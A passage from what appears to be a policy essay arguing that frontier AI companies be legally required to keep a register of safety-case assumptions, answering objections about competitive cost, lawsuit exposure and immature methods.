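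The cost of this work is another reason to make it compulsory, because a company that does it voluntarily may lose customers to one that does not. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards. The company had already called for mandatory national safety regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, an article by its chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI might not welcome this particular rule, but its support for regulation makes it harder to argue that any compulsory requirement would be ruinous.

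The risk of lawsuits is a more serious objection. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its guardrails. The attorney general argues, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that OpenAI itself concedes that its technology threatens humanity's survival. After reading that, a company lawyer would hesitate to approve an entry stating that the evidence for elicitation was weak, and would probably suggest "considered adequate" instead. Legislators could bar plaintiffs from using an entry as an admission but let them prove the same facts in other ways. If the protection were too broad, companies could shield damaging facts from lawsuits by entering them in the register.

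Finally, the methods are immature. Feakins and colleagues describe the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as nascent, and OpenAI expected to keep revising its guidelines within weeks of publishing them. A statute that fixed a register's exact form now could oblige companies to keep using it after researchers had found something better. This is a good reason to keep the format out of the statute, but a weaker reason to have no requirement. Legislators could require an owner, an invalidating observation and a deadline for each load-bearing assumption, and let an office like New York's set the layout, the compulsory subjects and the length of the main list, and revise them as evidence came in.
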